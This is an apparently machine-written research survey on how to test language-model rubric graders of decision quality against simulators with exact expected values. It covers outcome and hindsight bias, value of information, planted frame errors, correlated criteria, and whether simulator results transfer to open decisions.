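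In a simulator, a grader has no good reason to let the outcome affect the grade if its prompt contains everything the agent knew, including the rules, the probabilities and the record of past events. If the prompt leaves something out, the outcome can be useful evidence. For example, a grader that isn't shown an arm's earlier payoffs in a bandit problem has good reason to use the latest payoff to estimate how good the arm is.

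A grader might also have all the facts but be unable to work out each action's expected value from them. In a long inventory simulation, a shortage could then be reasonable evidence that an order was too small. Researchers can test for this by adding the exact expected value of every action to the prompt. If the scores still change with the outcome, uncertainty about those values can't be the reason.

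### What language models learn from bad luck

No published study appears to have run the outcome swap on a rubric grader and compared the result with exact expected values. In the closest experiment, *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested how chance affects the lessons that models write for later use. He invented 256 recurring tasks, each with two tools and a log of 180 to 365 past runs per tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. A scripted agent used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned a success or a temporary failure.

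Each of 11 models then wrote a lesson from the run, following instructions from ReasoningBank, a system that gives agents a memory of earlier runs. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, and also 0.4% when the lesson was written from a success.

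One failure is almost no evidence against a tool with such a long record, unless it is a sign that something is currently wrong with the tool. For example, it lowers a success rate of 204 out of 240 from 85.0% to 84.6%. Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent, which ruled out the exception. With those logs, the lesson raised the effect of the previous outcome by 4.2 percentage points, compared with 18.1 points with the other half. Only the 4.2-point increase is clearly an error, because the models with the other logs had to guess whether the failure meant anything.

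A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect (0.2 points). Researchers testing graders should therefore also have them score each response without an outcome, to separate the penalty for bad luck from the bonus for good luck, because outcome sensitivity combines the two.

The effect of a chance failure varied widely across models, reaching 35.2 points for one. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, showed a clear effect. Nakayashiki ruled out an effect of 10 points or more for the three Claude and two GPT models.

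Writing a lesson differs from grading, and part of the effect may come from the instructions. After failures, ReasoningBank uses a separate instruction to write recovery procedures, which suggests that something needs fixing. When Nakayashiki used one instruction for both outcomes and let the model answer that nothing needed to change, the rate of choosing the worse tool fell from 11.6% to 3.1%. Each model also read its own lessons, so the experiment doesn't separate misjudging a failure from following bad advice too closely.

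Tests of hindsight bias use probability estimates instead of choices. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) counts a model as biased if its estimate moves towards the true value after the model sees it. Nakayashiki also cites a replication of a study on legal responsibility in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people. That task is closer to grading because it requires judging someone's conduct after the result is known.

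### Withholding the outcome or asking the grader to ignore it

The simplest remedy is to grade the decision without showing the outcome. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, do this in 24 games that mix cooperation and competition. Their grader, Claude Opus 4.5, receives the agent's reasons at each step together with the game state, the history and the information observable at that step. It scores qualities such as how the agent models its opponents and updates its beliefs. The reasoning score for a whole game is the average over its $T$ steps:

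$$V = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(c_t, x_t)$$

where $J$ is the grader's score, $c_t$ is the agent's explanation and $x_t$ is the context. The results of earlier rounds belong in the context because the agent knew them. The result of the current decision doesn't.

Separate programs score the agents' behavior. In the hardest group of games, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 76.2 out of 100 for both behavior and reasoning. Its reasoning-focused version, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, scored 78.2 for behavior and 94.0 for reasoning. The grader's input excludes later results, so better results can't directly explain the 17.8-point increase in the reasoning score. But the behavior scores combine measures such as payoffs and cooperation rates, so they don't show whether the higher-scoring reasoning led to choices with higher expected value.

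Telling a grader to ignore the outcome is easier than removing it from a long record, but less reliable. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested similar instructions to ignore race and gender. They gave two older models 520 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared each answer with the same model's answer when the description left out race and gender. The table shows the average distance between the two answers, measured in the log odds of "yes".

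| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a version with them removed, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from what the model would have said without the information. The instruction to answer as if it didn't know the information moved them furthest, and this is close to asking a grader to consider only what the agent knew at the time. Some of the instructions still reduced the average difference between groups. Similarly, an instruction to a grader could bring outcome sensitivity closer to zero while moving individual scores further from those given without an outcome. Researchers should therefore also report the average absolute difference from the score without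 an outcome, and compare it with how much scores vary when the grader reads the same text twice.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tests how knowing the outcome affects models' estimates, using 90 everyday situations with two possible outcomes each. In separate sessions, models estimated the likelihood of an outcome before and after learning what happened. In one version of the later question, they had to set the outcome aside and predict from the situation alone.

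Hindsight bias would make the later estimate higher, but it was slightly lower for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings when they were told to set the outcome aside. The upper confidence bounds for the change were between 0.3 and 2.4 percentage points below zero. Removing the instruction raised the estimate by 3.93 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.85 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher setting. The instruction may have made these models overcorrect, although Jhang doesn't identify a cause. The situations are also public, so the models may have seen them before.

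Nakayashiki's results suggest that instructions can still help somewhat. He added three sentences telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known before the outcome, and not to treat one outcome as proof. After a chance failure, the rate of choosing the worse tool fell from 11.6% to 7.5%, but remained far above the 0.4% with an irrelevant note.

Withholding the outcome works only if the rest of the record doesn't reveal it. Chip counts at the start of the next hand show who won the last one, and an agent may later call its own decision unlucky. Researchers can avoid both problems by ending the record at the decision. In games with hidden cards or roles, they also have to remove any information that the agent did not have.

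### When the reference contains hindsight

A grader that knows the result can look better if the reference it is compared with also depends on results. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* with agents that wrote tests for software bugs. A good test fails on the faulty code, passes once developers have fixed the bug and still fails after an unrelated change. Running a test on the faulty code is a first check, but the full check needs the real fix, which the agents never saw. Of 1,255 attempts, 208 passed the full check.

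Qwen3-32B graded each attempt on five criteria, first without the verdict and then with it. Yan and colleagues measured how often a successful attempt scored higher than an unsuccessful one, with ties counting as half. This figure, the AUC, is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. It rose from 0.728 to 0.831 when the grader saw the verdict. For a smaller model that reasoned before scoring, it rose by 0.071. Showing Qwen3-32B the real fix had no clear effect.

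The verdict in this experiment was not luck, because all 208 successful attempts were among the 722 whose tests ran and failed on the faulty code. A program that gave those 722 a high score and every other attempt a low one would have an AUC of about 0.75, higher than Qwen3-32B achieved without the verdict. Using the verdict to predict success was reasonable, but it made the grader's scores a weaker measure of how well it could evaluate the agents' work. Yan and colleagues note that many real evaluation systems show graders this kind of information by default.

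In a simulator, a grader that copied a chance outcome would agree perfectly with a reference based on that outcome. Its scores would still contain all of the luck when checked against regret. Researchers who use outcomes as the reference can therefore end up selecting the grader with the most outcome bias. Helzner considers outcomes a defensible measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

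The oracle in the student-advising experiment in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* uses students' final results, so it may count contacting a struggling student in week eight as a mistake because the student later passed. The paper reports that this oracle reversed the language-model judge's ranking. The reversal is weak evidence, both because of how the oracle works and because the paper has a single author, who works for a company, and its figures vary from one passage to another.

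Researchers can test whether a simulator's reference score depends on hindsight by redrawing the chance events that follow the decision and recalculating the score. Regret based on what the agent knew stays the same, but the gap between the quantity ordered and that day's demand changes with every draw.

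## Which criteria a simulator can test

Regret is a single number for each response, while the rubric scores four criteria separately. The total score can therefore rank responses well by regret even if one criterion works and the other three add little. *Autorubric* separates criterion validity, whether scores correlate with an external measure, from construct validity, whether a measure behaves as theory predicts. Agreement between the total and regret is evidence of criterion validity. Construct validity requires the information score to change with the information and the frame score to change with the frame, so each criterion needs its own reference value.

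The simulators differ in which criteria they can test:

| Simulator | Frame | Alternatives | Information | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker with fixed bets | Same for all | At most three actions | Beliefs about the opponent's cards | Pot odds, and whether the action follows |
| Bandits | Same for all, unless agents misread the pulls left | One per arm | What a pull reveals | Estimated values of the arms |
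| Newsvendor | Same for all | Many orders, but neighboring ones are almost equal | A forecast with a price | The critical ratio |
| Chess | Same for all | Often dozens of moves | Nothing is hidden | Lines of play and win rates |

### Information

The newsvendor's forecast had an exact value, and the same calculation works for any signal. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines that value as

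$$\Delta = R - R_{\varnothing}$$

where $R$ is the best expected payoff with the signal and $R_{\varnothing}$ is the best without it. *Value of Information* (2026) contrasts this with information gain, which can be large even when no possible answer would change the action.

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks around this distinction. An agent receives a request, such as scheduling drivers, with incomplete records, and can question an operator who knows the missing facts. The operator is a language model that the team calibrated on 79 sessions with people. It answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent learns nothing by asking "Any other constraints?"

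A solver calculates what each fact $h$ is worth:

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell_0(x),\ \ell_1(x)\}$$

Here $\ell_0(x)$ is the loss of plan $x$ without the fact, and $\ell_1(x)$ is its loss with the fact. Losses range from 0 for the best plan to 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. If one plan is best both with and without the fact, the fact is worth nothing. Many of the useful facts have a "twin", a worthless fact of the same form. In one task, for example, the first vehicle's early return time changes the best routes, but the second vehicle's does not.

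Before submitting a plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. This small preference for useful facts disappeared on 17 larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions on those tasks and learned 37% of the useful facts. A grader that gave credit for asking many relevant-sounding questions would overrate GPT-6.1 Sol.

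A fact can greatly affect the payoff without being worth asking about. In a candy-blending task, using the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best attainable profit from \$3,250 to \$2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so learning the price has zero value. The value of learning a fact also depends on what the agent already knows. The first vehicle's return time is worth 0.353 to an agent that has only the records and 0.007 to one that knows all the other facts. Researchers should therefore calculate the reference value at the point where the agent asks.

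Tang and colleagues use the worst case, which ignores how likely each fact is, so a constraint that applies one day in a thousand can get the maximum value. When the simulator supplies probabilities, the expected value of the signal is a better reference.

They also ran each task with every fact supplied at the start, to separate losses caused by missing information from losses caused by poor reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss was 0.03 with the facts supplied and 0.60 when it had to ask for them, so it could plan well but did not find out what it needed.

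Their study didn't include a rubric grader, but the twins could be used to test one directly. Researchers could write two responses that are identical except that the agent asks about a useful fact in one and about its twin in the other. The grader should give the first response a higher information score. The controls for the grader's own solution still apply, because the grader may have to work out part of the plan to know which fact matters.

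### Alternatives

One reference for alternatives is the share of high-value actions that the response considers, like candidate coverage in chess. If $H$ is the set of actions within a chosen margin of the best and $C$ is the set the agent considered, coverage is $|C \cap H|/|H|$. A second reference is the loss from what the agent left out:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \max_{a \in C} Q(s,a)$$

Coverage and loss can rank agents differently. An agent that considers only the best action has no loss but may have low coverage, while one that finds nine good actions and misses a much better tenth has high coverage and a large loss. Decision analysts would usually care more about loss, since the purpose of generating alternatives is to find a better one.

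Both measures need a rule for what counts as considering an action. If naming it is enough, an agent can reach full coverage by listing every legal move. It is safer to count an action only if the response gives a value for it or a specific reason for or against it. Researchers also need to group actions that are practically the same, such as newsvendor orders of 224, 225 and 226.

The call-or-fold decision is a poor test of this criterion because most responses will mention both actions. A better test would use problems with many distinct actions, where a good one is easy to overlook.

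### Reasoning

A simulator can separately check whether the stated probabilities are accurate, whether the calculations are right, and whether the choice follows from them. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses prompts that make the last two easy to check, because the model states a probability, calculates the expected value of each option and picks the higher one. In one worked example, the model can pay 50 or face a 20% chance of losing 300. The expected losses are 50 and 60, so it should pay.

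Paying 50 to avoid a possible loss of 300 is right whenever the chance of the loss is above one in six. If the true probability is 20%, an agent that states 60% is badly wrong but still correctly pays, so its regret is zero. If the true probability is 15%, an agent that states 20% is only slightly wrong but pays 50 to avoid an expected loss of 45. Ranking by regret alone would place the first agent's reasoning above the second's, while ranking by the error in the stated probability would reverse the order.

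A model's choices can follow from the numbers more or less closely. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared the probability at which models switched actions with the threshold in their instructions. Rewording the task without changing its meaning shifted the switching point in weaker models but mostly not in the strongest ones. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adds a statistical test of whether the stated probabilities drive the choices. It checks whether a model's actions help predict the true state even after accounting for its stated probabilities. If they do, the model has information that it left out of those probabilities, which a grader that reads only the text cannot detect.

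The absence of contradictions is a weak substitute for these checks. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) used a classifier to look for contradictions between consecutive steps of models' reasoning. Across seven models and four benchmarks, this measure did not correlate significantly with whether the answers were correct. With only 28 observations, a correlation would have to reach about 0.37 to be significant, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

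### Frame

The frame is the hardest criterion to test because the simulator usually fixes it. The prompt specifies what every agent must decide, for how long and towards what goal. In Cheraghi and colleagues' energy simulator, for example, every policy has the same frame, so the frame can't explain why one policy earned more than another.

Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. If a criterion correlates with regret at $r$ in a varied set of responses, and a narrower set has only a fraction $u$ of the original standard deviation on that criterion, the expected correlation is

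$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

assuming a linear relationship with constant scatter. A correlation of strength 0.6 falls to 0.18 when $u$ is a quarter. When every response has the same frame, even a perfect grader's scores are constant and the correlation is undefined. If a real grader's frame scores still vary and track regret, they must reflect something else, such as its general impression of the response.

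*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same effect in a statistic that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank responses. In simulations with the grader's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the responses varied. On 180 real gradings of short science answers, it was 0.52 for both Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and error-free verdicts. Zhu recommends always calculating the error-free figure as well. For a decision rubric, researchers can do this by correlating the true frame scores, instead of the grader's, with regret. If even the true scores show almost no correlation, a low correlation for the grader's scores is little evidence about the grader's accuracy.

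The remedy is to plant errors, because researchers can't count on agents to make enough of them. The sunk-cost error, letting money already spent affect a decision about the future, is well known in people. But *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found essentially no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B under any of 12 conditions, compared with about 35 percentage points in people. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to options, rejected further investment in all 2,000 responses. Mentioning earlier spending raised the probability it gave to investing from 1.00% to as much as 7.12% in one version of the task, but never changed its choice.

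A planted frame error has a computable cost. If $f$ is the mistaken version of the problem and $a_f$ is the best action in it, the cost is

$$L(f) = \max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_f)$$

with both values taken from the true problem. In the two-arm bandit, an agent that believes it is on its last pull chooses A. If three pulls are left, this wrong horizon costs 0.067. An agent that believes it has three pulls when it has two chooses B, which is still right, so that error costs nothing. Like the twins, costless errors make useful controls. They show whether the grader notices the mistaken frame or only the bad action that often comes with it.

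The simplest way to plant an error is to insert it into a finished response, but the rest of the text may contradict it, and the grader could catch the contradiction instead of the error. Another way is to give an agent a prompt with the wrong horizon or objective, then have the grader score the response against the correct prompt. The response will usually be consistent with that mistake.

Tests of graders in other fields offer a few safeguards:

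- *EngTrace* (2025) planted 120 defects in engineering solutions, half of them wrong digits and half conceptual errors. A grader got credit only if it flagged the altered step and did not flag the same step in its original form.
- *Time to REFLECT* (2026) recorded which scores each planted error should lower, and had people check whether the edit did what the researchers intended.
- *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) counted a grader's explanation as correct only if it named the planted error. A general remark that the other answer was better did not count.

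These precautions matter because a grader that ignores irrelevant edits can also miss relevant ones. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), seven graders scored 0.945 for stability under irrelevant edits but only 0.319 for responsiveness to edits that changed the quality they were supposed to judge.

Researchers can plant errors to test whether a grader can detect a bad frame. Because they choose how common and obvious those errors are, they should report detection separately from agreement on natural responses.

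### One response scored on all four criteria

The problem, the response and the grader's scores in this example are all invented. A newsvendor buys papers for 3 francs each and sells them for 12, and demand is uniform from 0 to 300. The newsvendor has already paid a non-refundable stall fee of 400 francs. They can order 75, 150, 225 or 300 papers now, or pay 100 francs for a report on whether demand will be above or below 150 and then order any quantity. The goal is to maximize average profit.

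Leaving out the stall fee, the four immediate orders are worth 562.50, 900, 1,012.50 and 900 francs. Buying the report is the best option, worth 1,081.25 after its price. An agent responds:

> The stall cost 400 francs, so today's sales have to earn that back. I could order 75 or 150 papers. I could also buy the report, but then I'd have to earn back another 100. If I order 75 papers, I need to sell about 52 to make 400 francs, and the chance of that is 83%. If I order 150, I need to sell about 71, and the chance is 76%. I'll order 75.

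Counting options within 10% of the best as high-value leaves the report and the order of 225.

| Criterion | Reference value | Grader's score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | The best action for the stated goal loses 518.75 francs | 8 |
| Alternatives | One of the two high-value options considered, including the best | 6 |
| Information | Report worth 168.75 and priced at 100, but not bought | 7 |
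| Reasoning | Both probabilities correct, and the choice follows from the stated goal | 9 |

The average score is 7.5, although the order gives up 48% of the attainable profit. The grader is right about the reasoning, because ordering 75 papers does give the best chance of making 400 francs. Buying the report first would give at most an 81% chance. The serious mistake is in the frame, because the stall fee is spent whatever the seller orders.

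The regret of 518.75 consists of 68.75 for not buying the report and 450 for ordering 75 papers instead of 225. Both losses follow from the mistaken goal, although the first may look like a failure of information and the second a failure to consider alternatives. Considering an order of 225 would not have changed the agent's choice, because that order has only a 70% chance of making 400 francs. The reference values for different criteria can therefore overlap, so they should not be added up as shares of the regret.

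### Which criteria carry the agreement

The simplest way to find out which criteria matter is to drop one at a time, recalculate the total and see how much within-problem agreement falls. This works well if the criteria are fairly independent. Suppose two criteria each correlate with regret at −0.6. If they correlate with each other at 0.3, together they explain 55% of the variance in regret. Either one alone explains 36%, so dropping one loses 19 percentage points. If they correlate at 0.9, together they explain only 38%, and dropping either loses 2 points. Both would then look unnecessary, although dropping both would lose all 38 points. Researchers should also test each criterion alone and drop criteria in groups.

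If the grader gives its own overall score, dropping a criterion means running the grader again with a shorter rubric. It helps to check first how far the overall score depends on the criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calls this dependence schematic adherence. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* measures a version of it by regressing the overall score on the criterion scores, with and without their squares and products, and taking the better fit.

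Regression can also estimate a weight for each criterion. For two responses $i$ and $j$ to the same problem, a suitable model is

$$P(i \text{ has lower regret}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_k \beta_k (c_{ki} - c_{kj})}}$$

where $c_{ki}$ is response $i$'s score on criterion $k$ and $\beta_k$ is the weight. Using differences within a problem removes the effect of its difficulty. All the pairs from one problem should stay together when researchers test the predictions on new data.

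Correlated criteria make these weights unstable. If frame and reasoning scores almost always rise and fall together, a model that puts all the weight on one predicts nearly as well as a model that puts it all on the other, and a few unusual responses determine which fits better. In an ordinary linear regression with four criteria that all correlate with one another at 0.9, the weights' standard errors are about 2.8 times as large as they would be if the criteria were uncorrelated. Matching the precision of uncorrelated criteria would take about 7.6 times as many responses, compared with 1.2 times as many at a correlation of 0.3. The correlations of 0.9 or above in *Brittlebench* suggest that the 0.9 case is realistic.

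Part of the correlation comes from the halo effect, where a general impression influences every score. *LLM Judges as Raters* tried to reduce this effect by having six of the cheaper graders in its essay study score each criterion in a separate call. The median correlation left after accounting for the essays' overall quality fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The test was exploratory, and one of the six graders did not improve. Rao also had ordinary language models judge one criterion at a time for this reason. Separate calls can't remove correlations in the responses themselves, since agents that frame a problem well may also reason well. Planted errors can remove these correlations because each error changes one criterion while leaving the others much the same.

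In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) treat a rubric as part of a measuring instrument, so the same grader with two rubrics counts as two instruments. They check whether the criteria are well formed, whether the scores are reliable and predict human preferences, and whether a response can score high while violating a criterion's intent. They compared six sources of rubrics, and none was best on every check.

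One of their measures shows how many separate things a rubric is measuring. It is calculated from the eigenvalues of the criterion scores' covariance matrix, which describe how the variation is spread over independent directions:

$$\text{effective dimensions} = e^{-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$th eigenvalue's share of their sum. Four criteria with equal variances and correlations of 0.9 have only 1.4 effective dimensions, while correlations of 0.3 give 3.6. For a decision rubric, researchers should first subtract each problem's average scores so that differences in difficulty do not count as a dimension.

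Roy and colleagues also fit a regression on score differences like the one above, with a penalty on large weights, but they predict human preferences instead of regret. The penalty makes the weights steadier by spreading them over correlated criteria, but it doesn't show which of those criteria is responsible.

In the exploitability test, one model writes responses meant to score high on a criterion while violating its intent, and a second model judges whether they succeed. When the second model reported a violation, a majority of three people agreed 72.7% of the time. A simulator could replace the second model for some criteria. For example, if a response praises a forecast at length and buys it for more than it is worth, the solver can show that a high information score is undeserved.

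They also selected criteria by checking whether the preferred response usually scored higher on them. This raised the graders' accuracy at predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, but the original rubric had been less accurate than all five alternatives, and the improved one only matched the best of them. The same method would work with regret, keeping a criterion if the response with lower regret usually scores higher on it. But in a simulator that gives every agent the same frame, the method would discard a good frame criterion because the responses never tested it.

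## From simulators to open decisions and to training

Developers want decision-quality graders for open decisions, such as which supplier to use or whether to close a clinic, where no program can compute each option's expected value. A simulator test helps them only if a grader that agrees with expected value in the simulator is also more likely to grade open decisions well. People disagree about whether this holds, partly because they disagree about what makes a decision good.

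### Solved problems as a minimum test

One view is that a grader should have to do well in the simulator before anyone trusts it with open decisions. A call-or-fold decision in poker has a clear goal, two alternatives and known odds. A business decision also has a goal, alternatives and odds, but each is less certain. If a grader prefers a fold that gives up 10 chips on average, it has failed to weigh a probability against a payoff, and it is unlikely to do better when both are estimates. Its mistakes would also be harder to notice in a business decision, so anyone who wants to use it there should have to show that it works.

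This argument assumes that an open decision is a harder version of the same task, which isn't always true. A language model that misreads chess positions may have no trouble reading a hiring plan, because the plan is in ordinary prose. But a grader that ignores the size of a payoff could make that mistake in any decision. Researchers should therefore find out why a grader failed before they generalize from the failure.

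### Process as the standard

Decision analysts such as Howard and Abbas judge a decision only by the thought behind it. For them, expected value is the result of reasoning well from the decision maker's own alternatives, beliefs and values, so it can't be used to overrule that reasoning. Two people with different beliefs can both decide well and choose differently. In the first poker example, a player with good grounds for putting the chance of winning at 20% instead of 30% should fold, because by that estimate calling loses 10 chips on average.

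The objection is weaker when the simulator gives every agent the odds, the payoffs and the goal. All agents then have the same information and values, and sound reasoning from them leads to an action with the highest expected value. A grader that regularly gives higher scores to worse actions fails by the decision analysts' own standard. In a single case, poor reasoning can still lead to a good action, as when the newsvendor guesses a round number that happens to be near the best order.

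The process view also depends on the Decision Education Foundation's claim that better decisions bring better outcomes on average. If that claim were false, there would be little reason to care whether a decision followed the process.

### Small worlds and large ones

A third view holds that problems with known odds differ in kind from problems with unknown odds. The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected-utility theory its modern foundation in the 1950s, used the term "small world" for a problem simple enough for the decision maker to list every relevant action, state of affairs and consequence. He thought no one could plan even a picnic this way. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer builds on this distinction in his work on ecological rationality, the idea that a strategy is rational to the extent it suits its environment. He argues that simple rules often beat elaborate calculation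 when people have to estimate the odds from little data.

The newsvendor problem can illustrate his point. Suppose a paper costs 5 francs and sells for 12, and demand is uniform from 0 to 300, but the seller doesn't know this and has seen only three days of demand. The critical ratio is 7/12, or 58%. A seller who applies the textbook method orders the smallest quantity that would have covered demand on at least 58% of those days, which is the middle of the three observed demands. Another seller ignores costs and orders the average of the three.

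The best order is 175, and the expected regret of any rule is its average squared distance from 175, divided by 50. The middle value averages 150 with a variance of 4,500, and the average of three also centers on 150 but has a variance of only 2,500:

$$\text{middle value: } \frac{25^2 + 4{,}500}{50} = 102.5 \qquad \text{average: } \frac{25^2 + 2{,}500}{50} = 62.5$$

The cruder rule loses 40 francs less per day than the textbook method, which does better only after about 20 days of data. A grader that rewards any mention of the critical ratio would seem accurate in a simulator where the prompt gives the distribution, but here it would score the worse rule higher.

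Researchers can include this kind of ignorance in a test by hiding the distribution from both the agent and the grader. But they still have to choose which distributions the simulator draws from, and the ranking of the two rules depends on that choice. In an open decision, the agent may not know what could happen. Gigerenzer's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that success in a simulator carries over to open decisions. A grader's failure when the odds are known still matters, because people also face known or nearly known odds outside simulators, for example in insurance.

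### Why failure counts for more than success

A grader may pass a simulator test only because it solved the problems itself, but a failure is harder to dismiss. A developer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much either result should change their confidence in the grader.

Suppose a developer starts by giving a grader an even chance of being reliable on open decisions. A reliable grader would pass the simulator test 90% of the time. An unreliable one would pass 60% of the time, because it can often solve the problems. These figures are invented, but they give

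$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9}{0.9+0.6} = 60\% \qquad P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.1}{0.1+0.4} = 20\%$$

A pass raises the developer's confidence that the grader is reliable by 10 percentage points, and a failure lowers it by 30. Controls for the grader's own solution make a pass stronger evidence. If they cut an unreliable grader's chance of passing to 20%, a pass raises the developer's confidence to 82%.

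The calculation also shows when a failure means nothing. If a reliable grader would fail as often as an unreliable one, the developer should remain at 50%. This can happen when the simulator's payoffs differ from what the principal, the person or organization the agent acts for, actually wants. Take the same poker call, worth 10 chips on average, and a player with 60 chips left who values money logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same. Calling leaves 210 chips with a 30% chance and 10 chips with a 70% chance. To this player, that gamble is worth only as much as a certain 25 chips:

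$$e^{\,0.3\ln 210 \,+\, 0.7\ln 10} \approx 25$$

Folding keeps 60, so folding is clearly right. The same player should call only with about 363 chips or more. A grader that prefers the fold disagrees with the solver but may reflect the player's interests better. Researchers can check this by recalculating regret with a plausible utility function and seeing whether agreement improves. This defense fails if the prompt tells everyone to maximize average chips, because the grader has then not applied the stated goal.

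A rubric written for larger decisions can also fail on simulated ones for reasons that don't matter for the larger ones. Criteria about consulting the people affected or inventing new options make sense for closing a clinic, but every poker response will fail them, so their scores can't track regret. Worse, the grader may reward an agent for adding an irrelevant paragraph on stakeholders. The Strategic Decisions Group's scale avoids this in principle, since it doesn't reward more analysis than a decision is worth. Researchers should check whether the grader applies that limit to small decisions before concluding that the rubric would fail on large ones.

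### Do good processes lead to good results for people?

In *Does decision process matter?*, Dean and Sharfman (1996) followed 52 strategic decisions in 24 companies. They measured procedural rationality, which is roughly how much managers collected relevant information and relied on analyzing it, and political behavior, such as pursuing hidden agendas. After controlling for how favorable the business environment was and how well the company carried out the decision, they found that decisions made with more procedural rationality tended to be more effective, and those made with more political behavior less effective.

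This is close to what a rubric grader would need, because the unit of analysis is a decision and the measure concerns how it was made. But with only 52 decisions, a simple correlation would have to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant, and decisions made in the same company are not fully independent.

Later researchers have disagreed about related evidence on decision comprehensiveness, or how exhaustively a firm analyzes its strategic decisions. *Method in the madness?* (Samba, Tabesh and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of studies on this topic. Miller and McKee (2021), in *Decision comprehensiveness and the outcomes of firms*, call it generally well conducted but dispute some of its conclusions.

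McKinsey Quarterly makes a much stronger claim, that the quality of the process explained six times as much of the variance in decision outcomes as the quantity and detail of the analysis. Its process questions included whether managers explicitly discussed major uncertainties and views that contradicted the senior leader's. The ratio comes from a consultancy's own sample. As with correlated criteria, regression can't cleanly separate the effects of process and analysis, because almost no decisions with a very strong process had very poor analysis.

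Psychologists have more precise figures for people than management researchers have for companies. In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) gave adults hypothetical tasks that tested, for example, whether they ignored sunk costs, gave consistent probabilities and made the same choice whether a problem was described in terms of gains or losses. Participants also reported which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced, from throwing out spoiled food to bankruptcy.

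UBC Sauder's *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, an entry in a catalogue of decision-making measures, reports a correlation of 0.29 between competence and avoiding bad outcomes, which means the two share about 8% of their variance. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, the person with the higher competence score had the better record in about 59% of pairs of people.

*Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015) reanalyzed the data from the 360 participants, looking at each outcome separately, and found that 33 of the 41 were rarer among people with above-median competence. In the two statistically significant exceptions, the more competent half were more likely to have had over \$5,000 in credit card debt and to have got lost while driving. Participants reported their own outcomes, so some of the relationship could reflect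 differences in what people remember or admit.

Circumstances and general ability also complicate the comparison. Competence correlated at −0.52 with low socio-economic status, which can bring harder decisions and fewer ways to limit the damage. It correlated at 0.61 with scores on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. A later review, *Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020), reports that the link to outcomes remained after controls for intelligence, socio-economic status and demographics. A study of graders needs a similar control, because rubric scores could predict results simply by identifying the more capable agents.

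The relationship may not hold in every group. *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making* (Geisler and Allwood, 2015) studied police investigators, social workers and a general sample. *Decision-Making Competence, Social Orientation, Time Style, and Perceived Stress*, which apparently describes the same work, states that competence scores in two professional samples did not help explain well-being, daily hassles or bad decision outcomes. Professionals may differ less from one another in competence, which would weaken any correlation.

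The choice of outcome matters too. In Geisler and Allwood's general sample of 175 people, those who had avoided more bad outcomes reported fewer daily hassles (correlation −0.31) but were not significantly more satisfied with their lives (correlation 0.13). No measure of decision process could predict all of these outcomes well, because they are only weakly correlated with one another.

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues' tasks are more like simulator problems than a rubric, because researchers score the answers against fixed rules of consistency or correctness. The 0.29 correlation therefore modestly supports the idea that performance on artificial problems carries over to real life. But it comes from comparing people rather than different responses to one decision, and it doesn't measure how well graders judge decisions.

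### Environments with estimated values

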